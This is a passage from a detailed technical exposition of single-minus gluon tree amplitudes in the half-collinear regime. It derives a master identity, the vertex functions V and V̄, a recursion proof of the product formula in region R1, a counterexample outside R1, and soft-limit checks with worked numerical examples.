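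sg_{51} sg_{45} sg_{12,34}, −sg_{51} sg_{2,34} sg_{23,4} and −sg_{45} sg_{12,3} sg_{1,23}.

The additional contributions come from the principal values, which cancel everywhere except where two poles coincide. In the five-gluon example with slopes 1, −3, 4 and −2, the spikes alone give −5/4, and the coinciding poles add ¼, making the amplitude −1. Dropping all the principal values therefore gives the right answer for four gluons but not for five. Serrani and Skvortsov mention such contributions in a footnote.

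### The master identity

Guevara and colleagues keep track of all these contributions with a single identity. Its simplest case has two terms:

δ(a_1b_1 + a_2b_2) · [a_1/(b_2 + iε) + a_2/(b_1 + iε)] = −(i/2) (sg a_1 + sg a_2) δ(b_1) δ(b_2).

This is the four-gluon calculation in general form. The poles add up to (a_1b_1 + a_2b_2)/(b_1b_2), which the delta function in front sets to zero, and the spikes leave the two signs. The version for N terms is

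δ(Σ a_k b_k) · Σ_i a_i / ∏_{j≠i} (b_j + iε) = i^(1−N) [∏ Θ(a_i) − ∏ Θ(−a_i)] ∏ δ(b_i).

The step function Θ is 1 for a positive argument and 0 for a negative one. The right-hand side is therefore nonzero only if all the a's have the same sign. For N = 3, its coefficient is

−¼ [sg a_1 + sg a_2 + sg a_3 + sg(a_1a_2a_3)].

The three single signs come from the spikes, and the last term comes from the coinciding poles.

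The proof treats the b's as energies and takes the Fourier transform, which replaces each b_i by a time t_i. It also writes the delta function in front as an integral over a new variable γ. Every denominator 1/(b_j + iε) then becomes −2πi Θ(γa_j − t_j). In the term with a_i in the numerator, b_i has no denominator, so its transform is 2πδ(γa_i − t_i). Multiplying this by a_i gives 2π times the derivative of Θ(γa_i − t_i) with respect to γ.

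Each term of the sum thus has one step function differentiated and all the others left alone. By the product rule, the whole sum is the derivative of ∏ Θ(γa_i − t_i). Its integral over γ is the value of the product at γ = +∞ minus its value at γ = −∞:

∏ Θ(a_i) − ∏ Θ(−a_i).

The expression no longer depends on the times, so transforming this constant back gives a delta function in each b_i. The N−1 denominators contribute the factor (−i)^(N−1) = i^(1−N).

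### Preamplitudes and the vertex function V

With the iε kept, the short solution for the current becomes

PT_{1…m} = ∏ 1/(z_k − z_{k+1} + iε sg_{k,k+1}), with k running from 1 to m−1.

This is an open-chain Parke–Taylor factor, which has all the denominators of the Parke–Taylor formula except the one linking the last gluon back to the first. The sign next to ε appears because each factor was originally [k,k+1]/(p²_{k,k+1} + iε), and dividing the numerator and denominator by the bracket also divides iε by it.

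To find out whether PT still solves the recursion, apply the master identity with N = m. Let b_1 to b_{m−1} be the p² of neighbouring pairs of gluons, and let b_m be the p² of the whole list. For the a's, take

a_m = [12][23] ⋯ [m−1,m],  a_r = −a_m [λ̃_{1…r}, λ̃_{r+1…m}] / [r,r+1].

The condition Σ a_k b_k = 0 is then the formula for p² as a sum over cuts, multiplied by a_m. The identity gives

PT_{1…m} − δ_{1…m} V_{1…m} = 1/(p²_{1…m} + iε) · Σ_j [λ̃_{1…j}, λ̃_{j+1…m}] PT_{1…j} PT_{j+1…m},

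where δ_{1…m} is i^(1−m) times the product of all δ(z_k − z_{k+1}). The vertex function V is

V_{1…m} = ∏ sg_{k,k+1} Θ(−[λ̃_{1…k}, λ̃_{k+1…m}] / [λ̃_k, λ̃_{k+1}]), with k running from 1 to m−1.

Both ingredients of V follow from the condition that all the a's have the same sign. The step functions test whether every ratio a_r/a_m is positive, in which case the condition holds. The product of the sg's then gives the common sign, which is the sign of a_m.

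V corrects PT at the point where all the z's coincide. If V were always zero, PT would be the exact current. For two gluons, the ratio inside the step function is 1, so V = Θ(−1) sg_{12} = 0, but V can be nonzero for three gluons.

Once a correction has appeared for three gluons, it enters the currents for four, five and more. Guevara and colleagues include all these effects in one expression for the current:

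F_{1…m} = Σ PT_{K_1…K_A} · ∏ Ā_{S_a} δ_{S_a}.

The sum runs over all ways of cutting the list 1, …, m into consecutive blocks S_1, …, S_A, with A from 1 to m. The factor δ_{S_a} sets the same z for all gluons in a block, so the block acts as one massless particle whose λ̃ is the sum K_a of the λ̃'s inside it. The number Ā_S is the preamplitude of the block.

Inserting this expression into the recursion determines the preamplitudes. For any fixed division into two or more blocks, the sum over cut positions is the same as in the identity for PT, with blocks in place of gluons. It yields a PT for the blocks and a correction with a V. The PT terms reproduce the expression for F apart from the term with a single block, so the corrections have to supply that term. A single gluon has Ā = 1, and for longer blocks

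Ā_S = −Σ V_{K_1…K_A} Ā_{S_1} ⋯ Ā_{S_A}.

V vanishes for two blocks, so only divisions into three or more blocks contribute. Ā is therefore zero for a pair of gluons, and for three gluons Ā_{123} = −V_{123}.

### Putting the last gluon on shell

The remaining step is the limit in which the extra leg becomes a real gluon with p² = 0. The preprint gives the result as a consequence of the master identity and reaches the final recursion "after some algebra". One way to fill in the algebra is to use the identity a second time, with −iε instead of +iε in the propagator of the whole list and no other change. The outcome has the same form, but V gives way to a second vertex function:

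V̄_{1…m} = ∏ sg_{k,k+1} Θ(+[λ̃_{1…k}, λ̃_{k+1…m}] / [λ̃_k, λ̃_{k+1}]).

Now subtract one version of the identity from the other. PT drops out, and the difference between the two propagators is −iδ(p²). The result is

−i δ(p²_{1…m}) · Σ_j [λ̃_{1…j}, λ̃_{j+1…m}] PT_{1…j} PT_{j+1…m} = δ_{1…m} (V̄_{1…m} − V_{1…m}).

The sum on the left is the contribution of the division into single gluons to the current, with the last propagator removed. The amplitude contains −i times this sum. It also contains δ(p²), because the remaining gluon is massless, so the total momentum p of the others must satisfy p² = 0. This division therefore contributes V̄ − V to the stripped amplitude. The same argument applies to divisions into blocks, with an extra factor Ā for each block.

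With the minus-helicity gluon back in first place, the list is 2, …, n, and the recursion for the stripped amplitude reads

A_{1…n} = Σ (V̄_{K_1…K_A} − V_{K_1…K_A}) Ā_{S_1} ⋯ Ā_{S_A},

where the sum runs over the divisions of this list into two or more consecutive blocks.

The preprint's version, Eq. (21), also includes the division into one block. It sets V = 1 for a single block but doesn't state the value of V̄, so a reader could be left with a spurious term. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) sets both to 1 in the corresponding recursion for gravitons and starts the sum at two blocks. If both are 1, the one-block term is 1 − 1 = 0, and the two versions agree.

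### Three, four and five gluons by hand

For three gluons, the list is 2, 3, which divides into two blocks in only one way. V_{23} contains Θ(−1) and is zero, while V̄_{23} contains Θ(1) and equals sg_{23}. The amplitude is therefore sg_{23}. Since [12] = [23] in this case, this is the same as A_{123} = sg_{12}.

For four gluons, the list is 2, 3, 4. The divisions 23|4 and 2|34 contain a pair, whose preamplitude is zero, so only 2|3|4 remains and

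A_{1234} = V̄_{234} − V_{234}.

Each vertex function has two step functions. Writing Θ(x) as ½(1 + sg x) and multiplying by the signs in front gives

V̄_{234} = ¼ (sg_{23} + sg_{2,34}) (sg_{34} + sg_{23,4})

V_{234} = ¼ (sg_{23} − sg_{2,34}) (sg_{34} − sg_{23,4}).

In the difference, the products sg_{23} sg_{34} and sg_{2,34} sg_{23,4} cancel, and the mixed products double:

A_{1234} = ½ (sg_{34} sg_{2,34} + sg_{23} sg_{23,4}).

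Momentum conservation turns [2,34] into [12] and [23,4] into [41]. The result is ½ (sg_{12} sg_{34} + sg_{23} sg_{41}), as in the diagram calculation.

With these replacements, V̄_{234} alone is the four-gluon product formula. It differs from the general four-gluon expression by V_{234}, which can be nonzero only outside R1.

In the earlier example outside R1, λ̃_1 = (1, 0), λ̃_2 = (1, −2), λ̃_3 = (1, 1) and λ̃_4 = (−3, 1). The brackets are [23] = −3, [34] = −4, [2,34] = 2 and [23,4] = 1. Both ratios, 2/(−3) and 1/(−4), are negative, so V̄_{234} = 0 and V_{234} = (−1)(−1) = 1. The amplitude is 0 − 1 = −1, which matches the earlier value.

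A preamplitude other than 0 or 1 first matters for five gluons. The list 2, 3, 4, 5 has three divisions that contain no pair: 2|3|4|5, 234|5 and 2|345. For two blocks, V̄ − V is just the sign of the bracket between them. Momentum conservation makes these signs sg_{51} for 234|5 and sg_{12} for 2|345, so

A_{12345} = V̄_{2345} − V_{2345} − sg_{51} V_{234} − sg_{12} V_{345}.

Keep the same arrows 2, 3 and 4, and add λ̃_5 = (2, −3), which requires λ̃_1 = (−1, 3). The vertex functions for the full list depend on three ratios:

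| Cut | Bracket across the cut | Bracket of the neighbours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 \| 345 | [2,345] = 1 | [23] = −3 | negative |
| 23 \| 45 | [23,45] = 5 | [34] = −4 | negative |
| 234 \| 5 | [234,5] = −3 | [45] = −7 | positive |

V requires all three ratios to be negative and V̄ requires all three to be positive, so both are zero. V_{345} is also zero, because [34,5] = −2 and [45] = −7 have a positive ratio. V_{234} is still 1, because it depends only on arrows 2, 3 and 4. With [51] = −3, the amplitude is −(−1) · 1 = 1.

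All of it comes from the block 234, and a calculation that left out the preamplitudes would give zero. The eight-term expression gives 4/4 = 1 for the same arrows. The product formula can be compared too, because all the arrows except arrow 4 fit into a half-plane. With the cyclic order starting at gluon 4, it reads

⅛ (sg_{51} + sg_{45}) (sg_{12} + sg_{4,51}) (sg_{23} + sg_{34}) = ⅛ · (−2) · 2 · (−2) = 1.

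## Showing that the formula solves the recursion for every n

Evaluating the recursion on chosen arrows tests the product formula one chamber at a time. To cover every n, Guevara and colleagues instead analyze the recursion's terms in three steps. First, they show that in R1 the vertex function V vanishes for any list of outgoing gluons. As a result, only the term V̄_{2…n} remains in the recursion. Finally, they use momentum conservation to rewrite V̄_{2…n} as the product formula.

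The last two steps are mostly routine, but proving that V vanishes requires an insight. The preprint attributes this result to a "weighted-variance identity" but does not state the identity.

### Why V vanishes

For the list 2, …, n, the vertex function is

V_{2…n} = ∏ sg_{m,m+1} Θ(−[λ̃_{2…m}, λ̃_{m+1…n}] / [λ̃_m, λ̃_{m+1}]), with m running from 2 to n−1.

It is nonzero only if the ratio inside the step function is negative at every cut. Slopes make it easier to see why that can't happen. In the frame that defines R1, arrows 2 to n all point to the right, so ω_2, …, ω_n are positive. Call their sum Ω, and let z̄ be the average of the slopes z̃_2, …, z̃_n, weighted by the ω's. Then define

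x_a = z̃_a − z̄,  P_m = ω_2 x_2 + … + ω_m x_m.

The x's are deviations from the weighted mean, so their weighted sum P_n is zero.

Subtracting z̄ from every slope shears the drawing but leaves all brackets unchanged. After the shear, the arrows before the cut add up to (Ω_L, P_m) and those after it to (Ω_R, −P_m), where Ω_L and Ω_R are the sums of the ω's on the two sides. The two brackets in the ratio are therefore

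[λ̃_{2…m}, λ̃_{m+1…n}] = P_m Ω_R + Ω_L P_m = Ω P_m

[λ̃_m, λ̃_{m+1}] = ω_m ω_{m+1} (x_m − x_{m+1}).

Since all the ω's are positive, the ratio has the same sign as P_m (x_m − x_{m+1}).

In the drawing, P_m is the height of corner m above the chord, and x_m − x_{m+1} is positive if the path bends down there. So the ratio is positive where the path bends towards the chord and negative where it bends away. V is nonzero only if the path bends away from the chord at every corner.

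The identity that rules this out is

Σ P_m (x_m − x_{m+1}) = Σ ω_a x_a²,

where m runs from 2 to n−1 and a from 2 to n. To derive it, collect everything on the left that multiplies a given x_a. The result is P_a − P_{a−1}, which is ω_a x_a by the definition of P. The ends cause no trouble, because P is zero before the first arrow and after the last. This rearrangement is called summation by parts. The right-hand side is Ω times the weighted variance of the slopes, hence the name in the preprint.

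The variance of the slopes is positive unless they are all equal, in which case all the arrows are parallel and every bracket is zero. Otherwise, the terms on the left add up to a positive number, so they cannot all be negative. V is nonzero only if they are all negative, so V is zero.

The five-gluon example from earlier, with slopes 1, −3, 4 and −2 and every ω = 1, already has mean slope zero:

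| Corner between arrows | P_m | x_m − x_{m+1} | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | −2 | −7 | 14 |
| 4 and 5 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

The products add up to 30, and so do the squares 1 + 9 + 16 + 4. All three products are positive because the path bends towards the chord at every corner.

A product can be negative. In the four-gluon example with slopes 1, 3 and −3, the mean slope is 1/3 and the two products are −4/3 and 20. Their sum is 56/3, again the sum of the squares. One negative product is enough to make the amplitude zero, but V would need both to be negative.

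There is also a proof without algebra. If the corner farthest from the chord, measured vertically, lies above it, the path moves away from the chord just before that corner and back towards it just after, so it bends down there. If the farthest corner lies below the chord, the path bends up there for the same reason. Either way, the path bends towards the chord at one corner at least, so V is zero. The earlier argument for four gluons is a special case of this proof.

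Guevara and colleagues interpret the vanishing of V as a causality condition. In a footnote, they compare it to the largest-time equation, which relies on singling out the latest event in a Feynman diagram, much as the argument here singles out the farthest corner.

This argument requires the ω's to be positive. The earlier example outside R1 had λ̃_2 = (1, −2), λ̃_3 = (1, 1) and λ̃_4 = (−3, 1), with V_{234} = 1. The identity still holds for these arrows, with 6 − 4/3 on the left and 4 + 1 − 1/3 on the right. But Ω is −1, which reverses the link between product and ratio at the first cut, where the product is 6 and the ratio is negative.

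### One term of the recursion remains

The recursion also contains preamplitudes. For a block S of three or more gluons, every term in the preamplitude Ā_S contains a V whose arguments are sums of smaller blocks instead of single arrows. A sum of arrows that point to the right also points to the right, so the reasoning for V still applies. That reasoning doesn't rely on momentum conservation, so it holds even though the block leaves out some of the gluons.

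However, the mean slope must be that of the block itself. In the five-gluon example, arrows 3, 4 and 5 have slopes −3, 4 and −2. Their mean is −1/3, and their deviations from it are −8/3, 13/3 and −5/3. The two products are 56/3 and 10, both positive, so V_{345} is zero.

Ā_S is therefore zero for every block of three or more outgoing gluons, as it always is for pairs. It is nonzero only for single gluons, where Ā = 1.

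There are 2^(n−2) − 1 ways to cut the list 2, …, n into two or more blocks, which makes 7 for five gluons and 255 for ten. All of them except the division into single gluons include a block of at least two gluons and therefore contribute nothing. In R1, the recursion reduces to

A_{1…n} = V̄_{2…n} − V_{2…n} = V̄_{2…n}.

The preprint uses cyclic symmetry to rewrite A_{1…n} as A_{2…n1}, but readers can skip this step. The preprint reports the cyclic symmetry of the stripped amplitude without showing the calculation, and the proof doesn't depend on it. Gluon 1 has minus helicity and serves as the extra leg of the current. Because 1, 2, …, n and 2, …, n, 1 are the same cyclic order, the other gluons are in the order 2, …, n from the start.

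Because the recursion collapses in R1, the new signs at seven gluons, such as sg_{2,3456} and sg_{23,456}, also drop out. They occur only in terms that contain a V for outgoing gluons.

The same holds for most other signs. The recursion for n gluons can involve the bracket of any two neighbouring blocks in the list, and there are n(n−1)(n−2)/6 of those. V̄_{2…n} contains only 2(n−2) of them:

| Gluons | Brackets in the recursion | Brackets in V̄_{2…n} |
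|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 20 | 8 |
| 7 | 35 | 10 |
| 10 | 120 | 16 |

The row for five gluons matches the earlier example, where the long expression needed ten brackets and the product formula six.

### From V̄ to the product formula

The surviving vertex function, V̄_{2…n}, is the same product as V_{2…n} without the minus sign inside the step functions. Momentum conservation gives λ̃_{m+1…n} = −λ̃_1 − λ̃_{2…m}. The bracket of λ̃_{2…m} with itself is zero, so

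[λ̃_{2…m}, λ̃_{m+1…n}] = −[λ̃_{2…m}, λ̃_1] = [λ̃_1, λ̃_{2…m}].

The sign of this bracket is sg_{1,2…m}. Now write the step function as Θ(x) = ½ (1 + sg x). The sign of a ratio is the product of the two signs, so each factor of V̄ becomes

sg_{m,m+1} · ½ (1 + sg_{m,m+1} sg_{1,2…m}) = ½ (sg_{m,m+1} + sg_{1,2…m}).

The last equality uses the fact that a sign squared is 1. Multiplying the n−2 factors gives

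2^(2−n) ∏ (sg_{m,m+1} + sg_{1,2…m}),

which is the product formula. Guevara and colleagues cover the rewriting of the step functions with "one readily finds", and here the phrase is fair.

The preprint introduces the first step with the claim that V vanishes in R1 while V̄ "remains nonzero". This means only that V̄ is nonzero somewhere in R1. It is zero in many chambers, including the one with slopes 1, 3 and −3.

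The algebra in this step doesn't use R1 at all. The product formula equals V̄_{2…n} for all half-collinear momenta, inside R1 or outside. Its error outside R1 is therefore the sum of the terms that vanish inside. For five gluons, the correct amplitude minus the product formula is

−V_{2345} − sg_{51} V_{234} − sg_{12} V_{345}.

### A star outside R1

Five arrows of equal length show how large this error can be. Arrow 1 points in any direction, and each later arrow points 144° clockwise from the one before. Five such turns make two full circles, so the arrows laid tip to tail form a closed five-pointed star and add up to zero. Drawn from a common center, they point to the corners of a regular pentagon, the earlier example of momenta that lie outside R1 whichever gluon comes first.

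If the arrows have length 1, the bracket of two neighbours, such as [12] or [51], is sin 144° ≈ 0.588. For two arrows two steps apart, such as [24], it is sin 288° ≈ −0.951. The bracket of an arrow with the sum of the next two is therefore negative. For example, [2,34] = [23] + [24] ≈ −0.363. The brackets [23,4], [3,45], [34,5] and [1,23] have the same value.

The block 234 has two cuts, and the ratio at each is −0.363/0.588. Both ratios are negative, so V_{234} = sg_{23} sg_{34} = 1. Similarly, V_{345} = 1.

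For the full list 2, 3, 4, 5, momentum conservation turns the brackets across the three cuts into [12], [1,23] and [51]. Their signs are +, − and +, while the brackets of neighbours are all positive. V needs three negative ratios and V̄ needs three positive ones, so both are zero. The recursion gives

A_{12345} = 0 − 0 − 1 · 1 − 1 · 1 = −2.

The product formula gives

⅛ (sg_{12} + sg_{23}) (sg_{34} + sg_{1,23}) (sg_{45} + sg_{51}) = ⅛ · 2 · 0 · 2 = 0.

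The long five-gluon expression agrees with the recursion. Each of its eight terms, including the sign in front, equals −1, so the expression equals −8/4 = −2. To avoid sines, readers can instead use the arrows (4, 0), (−3, −2), (1, 4), (1, −4) and (−3, 2), in that order, for which all the relevant brackets have the same signs as for the star.

The whole amplitude comes from the two preamplitudes, which are zero in R1. Changing the signs in the product formula could not make it correct here, because a product of factors that are each 1, 0 or −1 cannot equal −2.

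The order of the arrows matters as well as their directions. If the same five arrows are arranged so that each turns 72° clockwise from the last, they form an ordinary pentagon. All ten brackets are then positive, every V in the recursion is zero, and V̄_{2345} is 1. The product formula also gives 1, although these momenta lie outside R1 too. Being in R1 is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the formula to hold.

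Guevara and colleagues promised that a later publication would give a longer general formula for the rest of the half-collinear regime. In their graviton paper, they mention that one exists for gluons as a sum over colour-ordered trees. Such a sum follows from substituting the recursion for the preamplitudes into the one for the amplitude until only single gluons are left. For the star, two trees contribute −1 each, one in which gluons 2, 3 and 4 meet first and one in which gluons 3, 4 and 5 do.

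### Checking cases and proving all n

OpenAI wrote that the formula had been "verified analytically" to solve the recursion, which means by a symbolic calculation that holds for every n and all momenta in R1. A numerical check, like the one GPT-5.2 Pro's Python code reportedly ran, tests the formula only at particular momenta.

For a fixed number of gluons, numerical checks can show whether the formula is correct. With four gluons, each corner lies above or below the chord, and the path bends up or down there. Only eight of the 16 combinations can occur in R1. The stripped amplitude is 1 in two of them, −1 in another two and 0 in the remaining four. Eight sets of arrows, one for each combination, therefore test the four-gluon formula completely. The number of combinations grows with n, with the amplitude nonzero in 2^(n−2) of them, and no computer could check every n.

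The four known cases also fit other rules. For example, one rule includes at most three arrows in the sum next to gluon 1, except in the last factor, which always contains sg_{n1}. Its factors contain sg_{12}, sg_{1,23}, sg_{1,234}, sg_{1,345} and so on. This rule is identical to the product formula for three to six gluons, so it would pass every test on those amplitudes. The two first differ at seven gluons, where this rule has the factor sg_{56} + sg_{1,345} and the product formula has sg_{56} + sg_{1,2345}.

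The rival rule fails when arrows 2 to 7 have slopes 10, 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4 and each has ω = 1, so that λ̃_1 = (−6, 0). The chord is then horizontal. The corners have heights 10, 10, 9, 7 and 4, and the path bends down at all of them. All five ratios in V̄ are positive, so the recursion gives 1, as does the product formula. The rival rule gives zero because arrows 3, 4 and 5 together slope down, so sg_{1,345} is −1 and cancels sg_{56} = 1.

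The rival rule is contrived, but as long as the evidence stops at six gluons, the only reason to reject it is that the other pattern is simpler. The proof makes that judgement unnecessary. It doesn't use the conjecture, so a reader who had never seen the formulas for three to six gluons could derive the product formula by restricting the recursion to R1.

Many proofs for all n use induction instead. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) assumes the Parke–Taylor formula for fewer gluons, inserts it into a recursion and obtains the formula for the next case. In R1, the proof needs no result for fewer gluons, because the surviving term V̄_{2…n} contains only the arrows. The step from fewer gluons to more happens in the derivation of the recursion, which builds each current from shorter ones.

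The proof is therefore only as reliable as that derivation. If V or V̄ contained a wrong sign, the three steps could still go through and produce a wrong formula. Comparing the result with the amplitudes for up to six gluons might not reveal the mistake, because the preprint presents those as solutions of the same recursion. The direct calculation from two Feynman diagrams is a better check, but it covers only four gluons. The signs also depend on Feynman's iε. Serrani and Skvortsov show that another choice of propagator multiplies each diagram's contribution by an additional factor for every internal line replaced by its spike.

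The best-known alternative to the Berends–Giele recursion can't be used as a cross-check here. The BCFW recursion, named after Britto, Cachazo, Feng and Witten, shifts some of the momenta by a complex parameter and reconstructs the amplitude from its poles in that parameter. Brandhuber and colleagues explain that this fails in the half-collinear regime because all the angle brackets are zero there. The denominators of the shifted propagators therefore vanish for every value of the parameter, so there are no isolated poles. The standard version also omits the iε and so recovers only the ordinary part of an amplitude, which is zero for single-minus amplitudes.

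## Checking the soft limit of each gluon

The soft theorem gives a test of the product formula that doesn't use the vertex functions V and V̄. As one gluon's momentum goes to zero, the n-gluon amplitude must become the amplitude for the other n−1 gluons times a known factor. Readers can take this limit of the product formula and check whether it gives the right factor.

### Where the theorem comes from

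In *Lectures on the Infrared Structure of Gravity and Gauge Theory*, Strominger (2017) traces soft theorems to work on electromagnetism by Bloch and Nordsieck in 1937, which Low and others developed in 1958 and Weinberg extended to gravity in 1965. Strominger presents the standard derivation in Weinberg's form.

Take any scattering process and add one outgoing photon with a tiny momentum q. In a Feynman diagram, the photon can attach to an external line, which belongs to one of the incoming or outgoing particles, or to an internal line. Suppose it attaches to an outgoing particle of momentum p. Just before the emission, that particle's line carries momentum p + q, so the diagram gains a propagator whose denominator is 2p·q. This goes to zero with q, and the diagram grows without limit. If the photon attaches to an internal line instead, the denominators stay away from zero, because internal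 lines are normally off shell. For very small q, only the external lines matter, and the amplitude becomes

Σ_k ± e Q_k (p_k·ε)/(p_k·q) × (the amplitude without the photon).

The sum runs over the external particles, with charges Q_k, and ε is the photon's polarisation vector. The sign is plus for outgoing particles and minus for incoming ones.

The sum does not depend on how the particles interact with one another, so the theorem holds for every process. It does not depend on their spins either. *A brief introduction to modern amplitude methods* explains this by the long wavelength of soft radiation, which makes the emission essentially classical.

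Lorentz invariance requires the amplitude to vanish when q replaces the polarisation vector ε. Every fraction in the sum then equals 1, so the sum reduces to the total outgoing charge minus the total incoming charge, which must therefore be zero. Weinberg (1964), in *Photons and Gravitons in S-Matrix Theory*, used this argument to derive charge conservation from Lorentz invariance.

For gluons, the colour order simplifies the sum. A soft gluon s between neighbours a and b can attach only to those two external lines. *A brief introduction to modern amplitude methods* (2013) treats the neighbours as spinless particles and adds the two diagrams:

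−√2 (ε·p_a)/(2 p_a·p_s) + √2 (ε·p_b)/(2 p_b·p_s) = ⟨ab⟩ / (⟨as⟩⟨sb⟩).

The sum vanishes when p_s replaces ε because its terms have opposite signs. The result does not depend on the neighbours' helicities or energies, because rescaling λ_a or λ_b changes the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

The Parke–Taylor formula shows this property directly. Removing a plus-helicity gluon s from it replaces ⟨as⟩⟨sb⟩ in the denominator with ⟨ab⟩, so the ratio of the two amplitudes is the soft factor. *Gravitational scattering amplitudes in collinear and high-energy limits* (2026) states that this form of the theorem is strictly valid only at tree level.

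### The soft factor in the half-collinear regime

In the half-collinear regime, the ordinary soft factor is zero divided by zero, because all three angle brackets vanish. The version that Guevara and colleagues use, Eq. (28) of the preprint, contains signs instead:

A_{1…n} → ½ (sg_{n−1,n} + sg_{n1}) A_{1…n−1} as ω_n → 0.

The soft gluon is n, and its neighbours are n−1 and 1. The soft factor is 1 or −1 if the turn from arrow n−1 to arrow n and the turn from arrow n to arrow 1 go the same way, and zero if they go opposite ways.

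A footnote in the preprint gives the conventional form from which this follows, but not the steps. They are short. In the frame with λ_i = (1, z_i), the conventional form becomes

𝒜_n → ( [n1]/(p²_{n1} + iε) + [n−1,n]/(p²_{n−1,n} + iε) ) 𝒜_{n−1}.

Each term comes from one neighbour. Since p²_{n1} = (z_n − z_1)[n1], the first term splits into a pole and a spike, as in the four-gluon calculation:

PV 1/(z_n − z_1) − (i/2) sg_{n1} δ(z_n − z_1).

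The second term splits in the same way:

PV 1/(z_{n−1} − z_n) − (i/2) sg_{n−1,n} δ(z_{n−1} − z_n).

The amplitude 𝒜_{n−1} contains delta functions that set z_{n−1} equal to z_1. The two poles are then equal and opposite, and they cancel. The two spikes sit at the same place and add up to

−(i/2) (sg_{n−1,n} + sg_{n1}) δ(z_1 − z_n).

This is the delta function that 𝒜_n has and 𝒜_{n−1} lacks. The factor −i turns the prefactor i^(3−n) of 𝒜_{n−1} into the prefactor i^(2−n) of 𝒜_n. This leaves only ½(sg_{n−1,n} + sg_{n1}) for the stripped amplitude.

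Unlike Weinberg's factor, this one doesn't grow as the gluon becomes soft, because the polarisation vectors in this frame scale with ω. In another footnote, Guevara and colleagues rescale the spinors to remove this effect, and the full amplitude then acquires the familiar pole, a factor of 1/|ω| for every plus-helicity gluon.

A more serious worry is that Weinberg's argument ignores emission from internal lines because it assumes they are off shell. In the half-collinear regime, every sum of the momenta satisfies p² = 0, so the internal lines are on shell too and this reason no longer applies. Eq. (28) therefore needs to be checked against an actual amplitude.

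Four gluons provide some. As ω_4 goes to zero, the other three arrows close up into a triangle, which makes sg_{12} and sg_{23} equal. The general four-gluon expression then becomes

½ (sg_{23} sg_{41} + sg_{12} sg_{34}) → ½ (sg_{34} + sg_{41}) sg_{12},

which is the soft factor times A_{123}. But neither of the two four-gluon diagrams has gluon 4 attached to an internal line. The first diagram of that kind appears with five gluons, and it needs a separate calculation, given below.

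### Gluon by gluon

The derivation works for any plus-helicity gluon a, with its neighbours a−1 and a+1 in place of n−1 and 1. In R1, we take the limit by shrinking ω_a to zero at fixed slope z̃_a, while arrow 1 adjusts to keep the polygon closed. The product formula must then become ½(sg_{a−1,a} + sg_{a,a+1}) times the product formula for the remaining gluons.

Gluon n is the easiest case. It appears in the last factor of the formula, where momentum conservation makes the second sign sg_{n1}, so the last factor is ½(sg_{n−1,n} + sg_{n1}), which is the soft factor. The product of the other factors, with m from 2 to n−2, is the product formula for gluons 1 to n−1.

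The soft limit of gluon 2 is just as easy to check, although the preprint doesn't single it out. Its neighbours are gluons 1 and 3, and the first factor of the formula, ½(sg_{12} + sg_{23}), is already the soft factor. In the remaining factors, λ̃_2 appears only in partial sums such as λ̃_2 + λ̃_3, and it drops out of them as it goes to zero.

A gluon a between these two affects a pair of factors, m = a−1 and m = a. Write

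p = sg_{a−1,a}, q = sg_{a,a+1}, r = sg_{a−1,a+1}, s = sg_{1,2…a−1}.

The second factor of the pair contains sg_{1,2…a}, which becomes s when arrow a is short enough. The pair is therefore ¼(p + s)(q + s). Without gluon a, its neighbours a−1 and a+1 become neighbours of each other, and the smaller formula has the single factor ½(r + s) in place of the pair. The theorem requires

¼ (p + s)(q + s) = ½ (p + q) · ½ (r + s).

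There are two cases:

- If p = q, the slopes rise or fall steadily from arrow a−1 through arrow a to arrow a+1, so r = p. The left side is ¼(p + s)² = ½(1 + ps), because p² and s² are both 1. The right side is p · ½(p + s), which is the same.
- If p = −q, the right side is zero. The left side is ¼(s + p)(s − p) = ¼(s² − p²), which is also zero.

In the drawing, adding a short arrow a splits one corner into two corners close together on the same side of the chord. If the path bends in opposite directions at these two corners, it bends away from the chord at one of them, so the amplitude is zero. If it bends in the same direction at both, it also bends that way at the original corner. If that direction is towards the chord, the extra corner multiplies the amplitude by 1 above the chord and by −1 below it.

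Only the step from p = q to r = p uses R1, because in R1 the sign for two outgoing gluons depends only on their slopes. The calculations for gluons 2 and n work for any half-collinear momenta, so the product formula passes those two soft-limit tests even outside R1, where it can be wrong.

Gluon 1 can't become soft in R1 because its frequency, ω_1 = −(ω_2 + … + ω_n), is a sum of terms with the same sign and goes to zero only if all the other frequencies do. Outside R1 it can become soft, but Weinberg's theorem then relates the full amplitude to one with only plus-helicity gluons. That amplitude is zero at tree level even in the half-collinear regime, because using the same reference spinor |r⟩ for all the gluons makes their polarisation vectors orthogonal, and |r⟩ can be chosen so that no ⟨ra⟩ vanishes.

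### The check in numbers

The earlier five-gluon example has outgoing slopes 1, −3, 4 and −2, every ω = 1 and amplitude −1. As ω_5 shrinks, [45] = 6ω_5 and [51] = 8ω_5 both stay positive, so the soft factor is 1. Without gluon 5, the path runs through (1, 1) and (2, −2) to (3, 2). It bends down at the first corner, which is above the chord, and up at the second, which is below it, so the four-gluon amplitude is −1. The five-gluon amplitude stays at −1 from ω_5 = 1 to the limit, as the soft theorem requires, since the soft factor times the four-gluon amplitude is 1 × (−1) = −1.

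The other rows of the table test different positions. The six-gluon examples come from inserting a flat arrow into the same path, first between slopes 4 and −2 and then between −3 and 4.

| Outgoing slopes | Soft gluon | Amplitude with it | Soft factor | Amplitude without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −3, 4, −2 | 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, −3, 4, −2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, −3, 4, −2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
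| 1, −3, 4, 0, −2 | 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, −3, 0, 4, −2 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The last row is the strongest test of a middle gluon, because the soft factor is −1 and the amplitude has to change sign. The third row is the weakest, since both numbers on the right-hand side are zero and an error in only one of them would go undetected.

The third row also shows that ω_4 has to be small enough for the soft factor to apply. At ω_4 = 1, the amplitude is −1, although the soft factor is zero. As arrow 4 gets shorter, the end of the path moves from (4, 0) towards (3, −4), which lowers the chord. At ω_4 = 1/5, the chord passes through the corner at (2, −2). For smaller ω_4, that corner lies above the chord while the path still bends up there, and the amplitude is zero. Guevara and colleagues state this condition explicitly in their graviton paper, where they take the soft particle's ω to be so small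 that the momenta don't cross a wall.

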